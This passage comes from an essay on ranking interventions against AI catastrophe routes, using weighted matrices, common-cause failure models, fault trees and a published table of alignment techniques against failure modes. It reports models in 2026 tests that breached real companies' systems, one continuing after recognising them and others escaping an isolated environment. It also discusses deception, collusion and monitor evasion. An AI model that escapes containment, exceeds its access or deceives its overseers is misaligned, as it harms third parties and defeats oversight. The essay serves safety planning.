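Even an equal split would not mean a funder should divide its money equally. The 6% for other catastrophes covers pandemics, nuclear war, permanent dictatorship and several more routes, so a biosecurity programme could reach only part of it. A commenter also objected that Open Philanthropy already did a lot of work on AI and biology. He argued that early detection, quarantine, contact tracing and fast vaccine production would help whether or not AI contributed to the pandemic. The entrants replied that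 an AI-designed pathogen might be highly novel, but agreed they should have talked to more researchers.

The commenter's point is about marginal value, which the estimate provides little information about. The estimate is still a reasonable basis for checking the other rows, since that takes very little effort. Moving money to them would require evidence of what the money could achieve there.

### If the weights are very uncertain

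Some people have a serious argument for leaving the weights out altogether. In 2022, Joseph Carlsmith published a report that broke the risk from power-seeking AI into a series of steps. According to *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, the report's reviewers all used the same framework and still reached estimates about six orders of magnitude apart. A planner who can pick from a range that wide can justify almost any ranking, and the formula will make the choice look more scientific than it is.

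Working out how much of the uncertainty affects the decision is better than going back to counting ticks, which weights every route equally. As the Delphi figures illustrate, an error that multiplies every row by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged, but it does affect whether the whole effort is worth the money. Some of the widest disagreements about AI may be of this kind, with one person giving every route ten times the probability that another does.

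The planner can replace the remaining single numbers with ranges. Suppose the probability of a power seizure is between 1% and 15%, and checks on power could remove between 10% and 50% of it. The value of the checks then ranges from 0.1 to 7.5 points. That range is too wide to rank them, but varying one estimate at a time shows which to investigate first. If the checks remove 40% of the probability, uncertainty about the probability moves their value from 0.4 to 6.0 points. If the probability is 4%, uncertainty about how much the checks remove moves their value only from 0.4 to 2.0 points. The planner would therefore learn more about the value of the checks by refining the probability estimate, for example by consulting a historian of coups, than from another study of how well the checks work.

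Break-even values require less precise estimates. Nobody can say whether the probability of power seizure is 4% or 6%, but people may have a view on whether it is above the point where the decision changes. With the other numbers fixed, checks on power overtake biosecurity when that probability reaches 6.25%, alignment training at 7.5% and monitoring at 10%. If everyone consulted puts the probability below 5%, their disagreements about the exact figure don't affect this choice.

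It is easy to misuse a break-even value by taking the number to compare with it from somewhere else. The Delphi figure for power centralisation is 18%, which is well above 10% and seems to put the checks ahead of monitoring. But the experts' other figures are higher than the planner's too. Their figure for AI misalignment, the nearest match for takeover, was about 17%, and for weapons and cyberattacks it was 21%. With those in the takeover and pandemic rows, monitoring would be worth

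$$0.3 \times 17 + 0.2 \times 21 = 9.3 \text{ points},$$

and the break-even point for the checks would rise to about 23%. The matches are poor, so the planner should not rely on the result, but it shows why all the weights have to come from the same source.

Some choices remain good under several sets of weights. The simplest way to find them is to ask people who worry about different routes for their probabilities, then calculate the values under each set. The four invented sets below each treat a different route as the most likely. The headings list the probabilities of takeover, pandemic, power seizure and gradual loss, in that order.

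| Intervention | Takeover most likely (10, 5, 4, 1) | Pandemic most likely (5, 10, 4, 1) | Power seizure most likely (5, 5, 12, 1) | Gradual loss most likely (5, 5, 4, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Monitoring of deployed AI | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Biosecurity | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Checks on concentrated power | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Research on gradual loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

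Monitoring ranks first under only one set of weights, but it never ranks below joint second, so four people who could not agree on the weights might still agree to fund it. Under the last set, however, monitoring removes only half as much risk as research on gradual loss would. The planner should choose the sets of weights before calculating anything, because it is tempting to drop one that gives an unwelcome answer.

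A few comparisons need no weights. In this example, monitoring and alignment training both remove 30% of the takeover risk, and monitoring also removes some of the pandemic risk, so monitoring is at least as good whatever the probabilities are. If the two routes are equally severe, biosecurity is better than monitoring exactly when a pandemic is more probable than a takeover, which people can debate without agreeing on a percentage for either.

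These comparisons depend on how much each intervention reduces each risk, which is also uncertain. If alignment training cut the risk of takeover by 50% instead of 30%, monitoring would no longer be the safe choice, because it would be better only if a pandemic were more likely than a takeover.

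## Allowing for defences that fail together

In the invented example, alignment training and monitoring each remove 30% of the takeover risk when used alone. How much they remove together depends on whether they work in the same cases. Training alone reduces the probability of takeover from 10% to 7%. If monitoring is just as effective when training has failed, it removes 30% of the remaining 7%, leaving 4.9%. But if monitoring only catches systems that training would have made safe anyway, the probability stays at 7%, even though the matrix has a tick for each intervention.

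The two could also complement each other. If monitoring worked only where training had failed, together they would cut the risk by 60%, to 4%. Some overlap seems more likely, because an AI system that has learned to look well behaved in training may also look well behaved to a monitor.

For any two defences,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{first fails}) \times P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first fails}).$$

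People usually estimate how well a defence works in general, but this rule requires an estimate of how well it works once the other defence has failed. A planner can ask an expert for that estimate directly. If the expert thinks monitoring would remove only 15% of the risk that remains after training, the probability of takeover falls to about 6%.

### Common-cause failure

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, because a single mistake can disable a pump and all its spares. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1989 manual, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, defines a common-cause event as the failure of two or more components at about the same time as a direct result of a shared cause.

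The definition leaves out cascades, in which one component fails because another did. A cascade would occur if an AI system got past alignment training and then switched off its monitor. Moving the monitor out of the system's reach might prevent this, but it would not help if training and monitoring both failed because the developer had cut the safety budget.

The manual also describes how a plant can avoid repeating a mistake. Staff service three pumps a month apart and test each one a month after servicing it, so they will probably find an error on the first pump before they repeat it on the third.

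The simplest way to put numbers on shared causes is the beta-factor model, which goes back to Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*. Let $Q$ be the probability that any one layer fails, and let $\beta$ be the fraction of its failures that come from a cause shared by all the layers. For $m$ layers,

$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta Q + \big((1-\beta)\,Q\big)^m.$$

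The first term is the shared cause, and the second is the chance that all the layers happen to fail separately. Only the second shrinks as the planner adds layers. Suppose each layer fails 10% of the time:

| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a fifth of failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.0% |

If the layers share a fifth of their failures, adding more layers can't bring the total failure rate below 2%. Two layers that share only a tenth of their failures would bring it to 1.8%. Once there are two layers, making them less alike may therefore lower the rate more than adding a third.

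This crude model treats the layers as similar and assumes that a shared cause always disables all of them. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual, plant records don't support the second assumption, but the model's results are often only slightly too pessimistic for up to three or four layers. The engineers could estimate $\beta$ from those records, but nobody has comparable records for defences against an AI takeover, so the value of one fifth used here is only an illustration.

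The formula also works only if failures are fairly rare. Training and monitoring each leave 70% of the takeover risk in place. If a fifth of failures again share a cause, the formula gives a 45% chance that both defences fail. That can't be right, because the chance would be 49% if the defences were independent, and a shared cause can't make them more reliable.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

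A planner who has no failure records can still ask which conditions would defeat which defences. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai did this for alignment research in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, posted in October 2025. They chose seven techniques and seven general failure modes, and judged whether each failure mode would give each technique a "non-negligible chance" of failing.

Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train AI. In training from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they prefer. Training from AI feedback replaces some or all of those people with another AI system that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable system, in the hope that the system will outperform the supervisor.

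The other four are less alike. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that go with a concept such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems. The developer then trains a stronger system on the combined result and repeats the process.

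The seven failure modes are:

- Cost: developers can't or won't accept the expense or loss of performance that safety requires.
- Progress: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Early deception: models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check each other cooperate against the people in charge.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
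- Hard checking: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Dangerous generalisation: a model behaves well in training but carries the wrong lesson into new situations.

In the table below, a cross means the condition could defeat the technique, a question mark means Dung and Mai were unsure, and a blank means they thought the technique would still work.

| Technique | Cost | Progress | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard checking | Dangerous generalisation |
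|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | | ✗ | ✗ | | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| AI feedback | | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Weak-to-strong training | | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Debate | ? | ✗ | | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | | | ✗ | | | | ✗ |
| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | | ? | | | |
| Iterated amplification | ✗ | | | | | | ✗ |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have nearly the same row. Human feedback has five crosses, and the other two have the same five plus collusion, which becomes possible once one AI system trains another. By these entries, a developer who already uses human feedback would cover no new conditions by adding the other two. In a coverage matrix, though, all three would get a tick against takeover. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the training process the techniques share, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data and the developer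 then adjusts its behaviour.

Dangerous generalisation causes six of the seven techniques to fail. The exception is Scientist AI, because it doesn't rely on teaching a goal-seeking system to behave well. If six techniques depend on solving the same problem, the Shallow Review's 29 agendas on it may not be too many.

Debate and representation engineering cover most of each other's weaknesses. Debate might expose a deceptive system, since some formal results suggest that honest debaters can win even against much stronger opponents. Representation engineering might still work in the other conditions where debate fails, except dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining the two. They would often favour a technique that fails in unusual conditions over a more reliable one that fails whenever the others do.

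The table takes the conditions one at a time, so it doesn't show when two conditions together would defeat a pair of defences. By the reasoning above, Scientist AI and representation engineering look like an even better pair, since no condition has a cross or a question mark in both rows. But both would fail if developers decided that Scientist AI costs too much and the ordinary systems they built instead learned early to deceive. Cost would rule out Scientist AI, and deception would defeat representation engineering.

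Some techniques may be impossible to combine. Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering are largely compatible, but debate and iterated amplification assume that a system learns its abilities and alignment in the same process, and companies don't train models that way now. Scientist AI might also need a new design. Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve, so that developers could switch to them if, for example, AI systems clearly began to resist being shut down.

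### How far to trust the table

The entries are the judgements of two people, who call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". A cross could stand for a 2% or a 90% chance of failure. The table therefore indicates where techniques might fail together, but doesn't provide a value for $\beta$.

Dung and Mai also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, though they call these promising parts of a complete defence. So their concern about shared failures applies to ways of building safe AI systems, and a developer with good monitoring might be better protected than the table suggests. The planner in the invented example can't use the table to work out how far alignment training and monitoring overlap.

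Some entries are also inconsistent with the text. In the table, iterated amplification is safe from early deception and collusion, but the text describes it as possibly prone to both. If the text is right, the technique has four crosses instead of two, and early deception defeats five of the seven techniques instead of four. Iterated amplification would no longer have among the fewest failure modes, which is one of the reasons Dung and Mai give for pursuing it. For Scientist AI, the table has a question mark under progress, while the text describes progress as a failure mode. At one point in their discussion, Dung and Mai treat representation engineering as safe from dangerous generalisation, although both the table and their detailed analysis mark it as vulnerable.

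The version in the July 2026 conference proceedings, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, has a slightly different subtitle but the same table and discrepancies. No one seems to have published a second set of entries for comparison. None of the discrepancies affects the finding about the three cheap techniques, which is the most useful one for a planner.

A more basic objection is that engineering models are better suited to equipment, such as pumps, than to an intelligent opponent. A capable hostile AI might deliberately make several defences fail at once, even if they had nothing in common. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), an essay in favour of stacking techniques, concedes that such a system might break every layer and push the correlation between failures to 1. The essay's answer is that the AI would not know exactly which defences it faced. That offers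 some protection, but developers publish a good deal about their safety methods, and an AI system may well have read it. Against such an opponent, the planner should treat any estimate of independence as optimistic.

### A second table for dependencies

A planner can do something similar for a whole portfolio by adding a second table, with interventions as rows and the conditions they depend on as columns. The invented example has four conditions: developers report honestly what their systems do, a contractor that tests several defences makes no serious mistakes, developers are willing to pay for safety, and AI capabilities grow slowly enough for people to adapt. A dot means the intervention would lose much of its value if the condition failed.

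| Intervention | Honest reporting by developers | Sound work by a shared contractor | Developers' willingness to pay | Slow capability growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | | ● | ● | ● |
| Monitoring of deployed AI | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Biosecurity | | | | |
| Checks on concentrated power | ● | | | ● |
| Research on gradual loss of influence | ● | | | ● |

The planner's reasons for each dot matter more than the dots. The same contractor tests both the training and the monitors, so one faulty test could make both look better than they are. Checks on power need honest reports because a regulator can't restrain the use of a system it doesn't know about. Biosecurity depends on conditions that no other intervention here shares, such as DNA suppliers screening their orders. Very fast progress might help someone design a pathogen that gets past screening, but health agencies could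 still detect the outbreak, so the planner leaves biosecurity's cell for fast progress blank.

The planner then returns to the coverage matrix and counts interventions in the same row as one if they share a condition. Takeover drops from two defences to one, because alignment training and monitoring share three conditions. The pandemic row still has two, since monitoring and biosecurity share none. Power seizure and gradual loss still have one each. Takeover therefore no longer looks as well covered as the pandemic.

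This count can be too harsh, because a shared condition does little damage if it almost always holds. Suppose training and monitoring do nothing unless developers are willing to pay for safety, and are otherwise independent. To keep the average cut from each at 30%, the cut has to be larger in the cases where developers do pay:

| Chance that developers pay | Cut from each intervention if they do | Takeover risk left with both |
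|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 4.9% |
| 75% | 40% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 60% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 100% | 7.0% |

At 75%, the shared condition raises the takeover risk by only 0.3 points, and monitoring is still well worthwhile. The second defence adds nothing only in the last row. A shared condition matters more when the layers are strong. With layers that each fail 10% of the time, a shared cause behind just a fifth of the failures made a joint failure 2.6 times as likely, whereas even complete overlap between these two weak layers raises the takeover risk by less than half.

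The choice of columns can distort the count of defences, just as the choice of rows can distort the count of gaps. Every intervention depends on electricity, so a column for it would reduce every row to a single defence. The planner should include only conditions that could realistically fail. Very broad conditions may also need splitting. For example, if the heading had been "willingness to pay" without specifying developers, it would have linked biosecurity to monitoring, even though governments would pay for much of the biosecurity.

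Conditions can also fail together. Intense competition would make developers less willing to pay for safety and would speed up AI development, so the columns for those two conditions are not independent. If half the defences in a portfolio depend on one condition and half on the other, competition could undermine them all at once.

The second table can also help planners find new interventions. A law requiring developers to report serious incidents might not block any route by itself, but it would support monitoring, checks on power and research on gradual loss. Dung and Mai conclude that political action to make developers more willing and able to pay for safety is crucial, because the techniques with the fewest shared weaknesses tend to be expensive.

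### One contractor, four developers

The contractor column reflects a problem that four AI developers ran into in 2026. They had Irregular, an outside testing company, measure how well their models could break into computer systems. The targets were supposed to be fictional, but the models reached real companies. Gold (2026) reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the company's case in August and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a test in May.

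According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), the cause was that the name of a fictional company overlapped with a real internet domain, and some of the test environments had internet access by mistake. Irregular has since said that the breaches disclosed by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were all part of the same issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that the breaches are therefore mainly evidence about how companies manage a supplier, whereas four companies separately losing control of their models would have been evidence about what the models can do.

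A planner would therefore have been wrong to count outside testing at four developers as four separate safeguards, or to count the four announcements as independent evidence of danger. The breaches happened in May, but Irregular didn't tell the developers until late July, which left time for the same fault to affect one client after another. The plant with the staggered pump tests would have had a better chance of catching a shared fault like this early.

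The next layer, the model's own conduct, failed differently in different cases. Google says that Gemini stopped once it worked out that the systems belonged to real companies. Anthropic's Claude carried on after recognising the same thing, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. That difference is a reason to want layers that depend on different conditions. However, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that developers deliberately switch off some of a model's safeguards in tests like these, to measure what it can do without them. The developers had therefore already removed one layer before the contractor's mistake removed another.

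The incidents also involved another column of the dependency table, honest reporting. On 7 August, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that Irregular would not say whether the fault had affected any other clients. Google had known about its case since July, but confirmed it only six weeks after Martin's article, once The Wall Street Journal had reported it. According to Qazinform, Google thought public disclosure unnecessary because the model's safety mechanisms had stopped it. Anyone filling in the contractor column in August would have missed Google, so a planner should ask developers directly which firms they use.

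None of this came close to a catastrophe, and Google says the companies suffered no damage. A shared contractor doesn't explain every breach of 2026. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) describes a separate case in which OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to leave an isolated environment and reach the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Hiring a second contractor would probably do little to prevent that kind of failure.

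Four developers can be safer sharing a contractor than hiring separate ones. Suppose any contractor has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake. With four separate contractors, the chance that at least one developer has an accident is about 34%, and the chance that all four do is 0.01%. With one shared contractor, both chances are 10%. If a single escaped model could cause a catastrophe, sharing a contractor is safer, and the planner should worry more about the quality of its work. Separate contractors are better if the world could cope with one accident but not with four at once.

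The case for separate contractors is stronger within a single company, because alignment training and monitoring protect against the same takeover, which happens only if both fail. A company could have one firm test the training and another test the monitors. But if both firms built their test environments from the same template, both tests would still depend on that template being sound.

A common standard could create the same problem. After the incidents, Irregular said it was preparing a white paper on how to run such tests safely. Its advice should make individual mistakes rarer, but if every firm followed it, a flaw in it would affect them all. Suppose a standard halves each layer's failure rate from 10% to 5% but raises the share of failures with a common cause from 20% to 60%. By the beta-factor formula, the chance that two layers fail together rises from 2.6% to 3.0%.

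## Allowing for routes that depend on one another

So far, the planner has added up the rows. Takeover has a probability of 10%, the pandemic 5%, power seizure 4% and gradual loss 1%, which comes to 20%. But this sum is the chance of at least one catastrophe only if no two of them can happen in the same future.

Whether this matters depends on what the planner wants to prevent. If each catastrophe does its own damage, the planner can add across routes however they are related, because a pandemic that kills a million people kills them whether or not there is also a coup. Adding can mislead for permanent catastrophes. In a Future of Life Institute interview about his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That can happen only once, so closing one route to it gains nothing in a future where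 another route leads there anyway. A planner who cares mainly about permanent losses therefore needs to estimate the chance that at least one such catastrophe occurs.

This is a separate problem from defences that fail together. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021), a blog post, sketches a model with room for both. Each source of extinction risk has several layers of defence, all of which must fail, and any one source is enough for extinction. If layer $j$ against route $i$ fails with probability $q_{ij}$, and everything is independent, then

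$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - \prod_i \Big(1 - \prod_j q_{ij}\Big).$$

The inner product is taken over defences and the outer one over routes. If defences tend to fail together, a route becomes more likely. But if routes tend to happen together, and each stays as likely as before, the chance of at least one catastrophe goes down, because the same few futures contain several of them.

### How one row affects another

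Rows can share a cause, such as an AI race or a single AI model. Saeri and colleagues point out that one model can enable cyberattacks, spread disinformation and speed up weapons development, so safeguards on that model could reduce many risks at once.

But a shared cause may hardly change the total chance of catastrophe. In the earlier example, a race with a 50% chance raised the chance of takeover from 2% to 6% and the chance of the pandemic from 1% to 3%. The chance of both catastrophes is 0.1%, compared with 0.08% if they were independent, and the chance of at least one is about 5.9% in either case.

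One route can also lead into another. Chin imagines an AI race that raises tension between countries and results in an authoritarian regime using AI to attack an autonomous weapons system. *A Critique of The Precipice* mentions that a nuclear exchange could leave humanity alive but more vulnerable to other dangers. In the invented example, the most likely link is probably from gradual loss to power seizure. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that power is spread out today partly because economies and states need people's work and consent. If AI removes that need, strikes and votes may lose their force, and a small group trying to seize power would meet less resistance.

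Some routes make each other less likely. An AI system that had taken control would be unlikely to let a general take it back, so AI takeover and power seizure by people partly exclude one another.

Finally, blocking a route can push people or pressures onto a different one. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, discuss review boards that would vet risky AI projects. They warn that one country's board may be unable to review research elsewhere and could miss secret projects. A strict board might therefore cause some risky projects to move abroad or become secret. In that case their risk stays in the takeover row, and the planner should enter a smaller risk reduction for the board.

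Displacement into another row is easier to miss. Suppose better DNA screening leads a terrorist to attack the power grid instead of using pathogens. The invented matrix has no row for that, so biosecurity would look better than it is. Alignment training could have a similar side effect, because a small group that wants to seize power needs AI systems that reliably follow orders. If training removed 3 points of takeover risk but raised the risk of a power seizure from 4% to 5%, its net value would be 2 points, less than biosecurity's 2.5.

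Commercial pressure can also shift from one route to another. If a law forbids companies to let AI systems act alone, a company that still wants the savings may have its staff approve whatever the system recommends. The law might then make takeover less likely but cause people to lose their influence faster. Nobody can reliably estimate the size of such effects in advance, so these cells may have to contain a minus sign instead of a number.

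### What closing one route gains

If closing a route leaves the others as they were, it prevents catastrophe only in the futures where that route would have been the only one. So

$$\text{gain from closing route } k = P(k \text{ happens and no other route does}).$$

For the pandemic, the answer depends heavily on how the routes are related:

| How the four routes are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Gain from closing the pandemic route |
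|---|---|---|
| They exclude one another | 20% | 5 points |
| They are independent | 18.7% | 4.3 points |
| The three smaller ones happen only in futures that also have a takeover | 10% | 0 points |

In the independent case, the chance of avoiding all four is $0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.96 \times 0.99 = 0.813$, which leaves 18.7% for at least one. Closing route $k$ takes the factor $(1-p_k)$ out of that product. The chance of avoiding catastrophe therefore rises by

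$$\prod_{i \ne k}(1-p_i) - \prod_i (1-p_i) = p_k \prod_{i \ne k}(1-p_i),$$

which is the route's own probability times the chance that none of the others happens. For the pandemic, this is $0.05 \times 0.90 \times 0.96 \times 0.99$, or 4.3%.

The bottom row of the table marks one end of the range, though few people would believe it literally. To estimate where in the range the true value falls, the planner can ask an expert how often an AI-enabled pandemic would happen in a future that was heading for another of the catastrophes anyway. If the expert says 40% of the time, closing the pandemic route gains 3 points.

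The planner also needs to know which catastrophes cause which, because the gain from closing a route can differ even when the probabilities are the same. Suppose the three smaller catastrophes happen only in takeover futures because a takeover causes them. Closing the takeover route then prevents all four and gains 10 points. Suppose instead that they happen in the same futures for another reason, such as the same reckless developers being behind them all. Closing the takeover route would then leave the other three in place. If no two of those three ever happened together, their combined probability would be exactly 10%, so every takeover future would contain one of them and closing the takeover route alone would gain nothing.

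### When the total risk is high

With independent routes, the gain from closing one depends on how likely the others are. Here are two independent routes that are equally probable:

| Probability of each route | Chance of at least one | Gain from closing one | Further gain from closing the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25 points | 50 points |
| 5% | 9.75% | 4.75 points | 5 points |

If one route has a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe, closing the other loses half its benefit, because catastrophe would happen anyway half the time. A planner could ignore this loss if the chance were only 5%.

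Ord works through how risks combine in *The Precipice*. *A Critique of The Precipice* calls his mathematics very solid, though it finds fault with other parts of the same chapter. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths tested whether people grasp the consequences by asking participants to divide a fixed budget among several independent existential risks. In one of their illustrations, people have a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% ($9\% \times 40\%$) instead of 3.2% ($4\% \times 80\%$). The participants spread their money more evenly than they should have and gave too little to the deadliest risks.

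So when risk is high, it can be better to concentrate money on the worst row than to put some in every row, because progress on other routes is worth little while the worst one stays open. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths suggest showing decision-makers whole budgets, each with its effect on the total risk, instead of one option at a time.

The effect is much weaker at ordinary levels of risk. A commenter calculated that another of their examples started with a chance of survival below 0.1%, and said the real chance of surviving the near term was close to 100%. Elga agreed that the effect makes very little difference when all the risks are near zero, and said Ord notes this too. Elga calculated that if the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small increase in the chance of surviving the greater risk is worth 10% more than the same increase for the other. If the chances are 80% and 99%,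 it is worth about 24% more.

The correction is small for Ord's estimates. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) gives his figures as one in ten for AI and roughly one in six for all existential risks over the next century. If AI risk is independent of the rest, the other risks come to about 7.4%. Removing the AI risk would then lower the total by 9.3 percentage points, compared with 10 if nothing else threatened humanity. This difference matters far less than the uncertainty in the one-in-ten estimate.

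The argument that a planner must cover every route because one open route is enough for disaster is strong only when the uncovered routes are very likely. If an independent power seizure has a 50% chance of happening, leaving it open halves the value of closing the takeover route. If it has a 4% chance, leaving it open lowers that value by only 4%.

Dependence also complicates a rule that Ord proposes for dividing the world's resources. If all risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which are more tractable, he would fund each in proportion to its contribution to total risk. *A Critique of The Precipice* objects that he doesn't justify the rule. Even if Ord is right, the pandemic's contribution in the invented example could be 5, 4.3 or 0 points, so a planner would have to work out how the routes are related before applying the rule.

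The Delphi experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Those 18 outcomes can't all be mutually exclusive, because their probabilities add up to at least 180%. If each had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If they tended to happen together, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single estimate. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask about the joint probability and that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated, so the 85% shouldn't be taken as the experts' estimate.

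### Drawing the links as a fault tree

A flat table has no good place to record these links. Engineers record them in a fault tree, which starts with the disaster at the top and works down through the events that could cause it. The events are joined by AND gates, where everything below has to happen, and OR gates, where any one event is enough.

Barrett and Baum drew a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more intelligent than people in every respect. In their scenario, people build an AI system that improves itself, or designs better successors, until it can dominate the world. Six conditions meet at AND gates near the top:

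- Self-improvement really can lead to superintelligence.
- Someone builds the system that starts the process.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the AI safe goals.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Preventing any one of these would close the route. OR gates further down make prevention harder. The starting system could have a new design, copy a human brain or be something else entirely, so stopping one kind of project would still leave the others.

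Barrett and Baum also show where each intervention acts. Review boards appear in two branches because they could stop a dangerous project from starting and could require the remaining projects to use containment. A coverage matrix would record both effects as a single tick. Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow from the boards to each kind of project, since a board might have more influence over a large dedicated project than over AI that emerges from existing networks.

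The timing of the starting system affects two branches in opposite ways. If someone builds it earlier, its self-improvement may be slower and easier to contain, but researchers will have had less time to work out how to make its goals safe. A policy that delays AI could therefore make safe goals more likely but containment harder. A planner who treats the branches as independent would miss this tradeoff.

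The type of gate can matter more than the probabilities. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build in beforehand, and label the gate "AND/OR?" because it isn't clear whether one measure is enough. If each measure independently fails 20% of the time, the overall chance of failure is 0.16% if any one is enough and 59% if all four are necessary. Barrett and Baum's wording about containment is similarly inconsistent, joining two failures with "or" in one sentence and "and" in the next.

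A small tree for two of the invented routes might look like this. The percentages under each release are conditional on that release having happened, and both branches show the same release.

- At least one catastrophe (OR)
  - AI takeover (AND)
    - A developer releases a very capable AI system without proper tests: 25%
    - The system pursues aims of its own: 50%
    - Nobody stops it in time: 80%
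  - AI-enabled pandemic (AND)
    - A developer releases a very capable AI system without proper tests: 25%
    - Someone uses it to make and release a pathogen: 40%
    - Health agencies fail to contain the outbreak: 50%

Takeover still has a probability of 10% and the pandemic 5%. After a release, takeover has a 40% chance and the pandemic 20%. If those two chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

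$$0.25 \times (1 - 0.6 \times 0.8) = 13\%,$$

compared with 14.5% if the two routes had nothing in common.

Alignment training attaches to the system's aims and biosecurity to the outbreak, while monitoring attaches to both stopping the system and catching the person with the pathogen. With the same cuts as before, their values are:

| Intervention | Value from adding the rows | Fall in the chance of at least one catastrophe |
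|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | 3.0 points | 2.4 points |
| Monitoring of deployed AI | 4.0 points | 3.1 points |
| Biosecurity | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Testing rules that halve the chance of the release | 7.5 points | 6.5 points |

The ranking doesn't change, so the flat table would have been enough to choose among these four. Biosecurity loses the most, because in 40% of the futures where it prevents a pandemic, the same release leads to a takeover. The tree is more useful for drawing attention to testing rules, which aren't among the planner's five interventions. Testing rules come first only because of an invented figure, but the planner now has a reason to find out what they could achieve.

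Barrett and Baum's tree has no probabilities and covers only one route. They also assume, for the sake of analysis, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, so a planner who disagrees would have to change the top event. Chin's more recent diagrams also lack probabilities, and each covers a single risk, so they leave out events that several risks share.

Feedback loops are harder still, because a fault tree has no natural way to show them. Chin's example is the 2010 Flash Crash, in which one large sell order set off selling by high-speed trading programs, and each program's sales triggered more selling by the others. The US stock market lost almost $1 trillion in value before prices recovered, all in less than half an hour. For risks of this kind, including gradual loss of control, Chin recommends a different engineering method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis.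 A fault tree is probably worth drawing only where two or three rows seem to depend on the same event.

### Closing one row at a time

A planner who doesn't have time to build a tree can ask, for each row, what the world would look like if only that route were closed.

How preventing takeover affects the other three routes depends on the method. If AI systems become reliably obedient, would-be dictators get a better tool, and people may hand over decisions faster because they trust the systems. If nobody builds very capable AI at all, the risk from the other three routes also falls, but humanity gives up the benefits. EA Forum's *Total existential risk* notes that AI increases existential risk but could also bring humanity closer to its potential, so a measure of risk alone would count only the first effect.

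Closing the pandemic route would leave the race and the other three routes largely unchanged. Some attackers would look for another weapon, and a hostile AI would have one fewer weapon available. If the planner expects these effects to be small, the estimated gain is close to the 4.3 points calculated for independent routes.

If checks against power seizure work by putting powerful AI into many hands, so that no one can dominate, more people will have access to a system that could help them make a pathogen. Checks that require several officials to approve certain uses would avoid that side effect.

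Closing the gradual loss route is worth more than its weight of 1% suggested, because people who keep their jobs and their say can still use strikes and votes to restrain a would-be dictator. Suppose closing it also lowered power seizure from 4% to 3%. The value would then be about 2 points instead of 1, more than the 1.6 points from the checks on power. Gaining those 2 points would still take research that closed the route completely.

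Whenever an answer names another route, the planner should record the effect in that route's row as well.

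## Turning the matrix into a portfolio

Suppose the planner can afford two of the five interventions, which all cost the same. On its own, monitoring would remove 4.0 points of risk, alignment training 3.0, biosecurity 2.5, checks on concentrated power 1.6 and research on gradual loss 0.5. Assume for simplicity that at most one of the four catastrophes can happen, so that points removed in different rows can be added together.

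There are ten possible pairs, and the planner's choice among them depends on the rule:

| Rule | Pair it leads to | Points removed |
|---|---|---|
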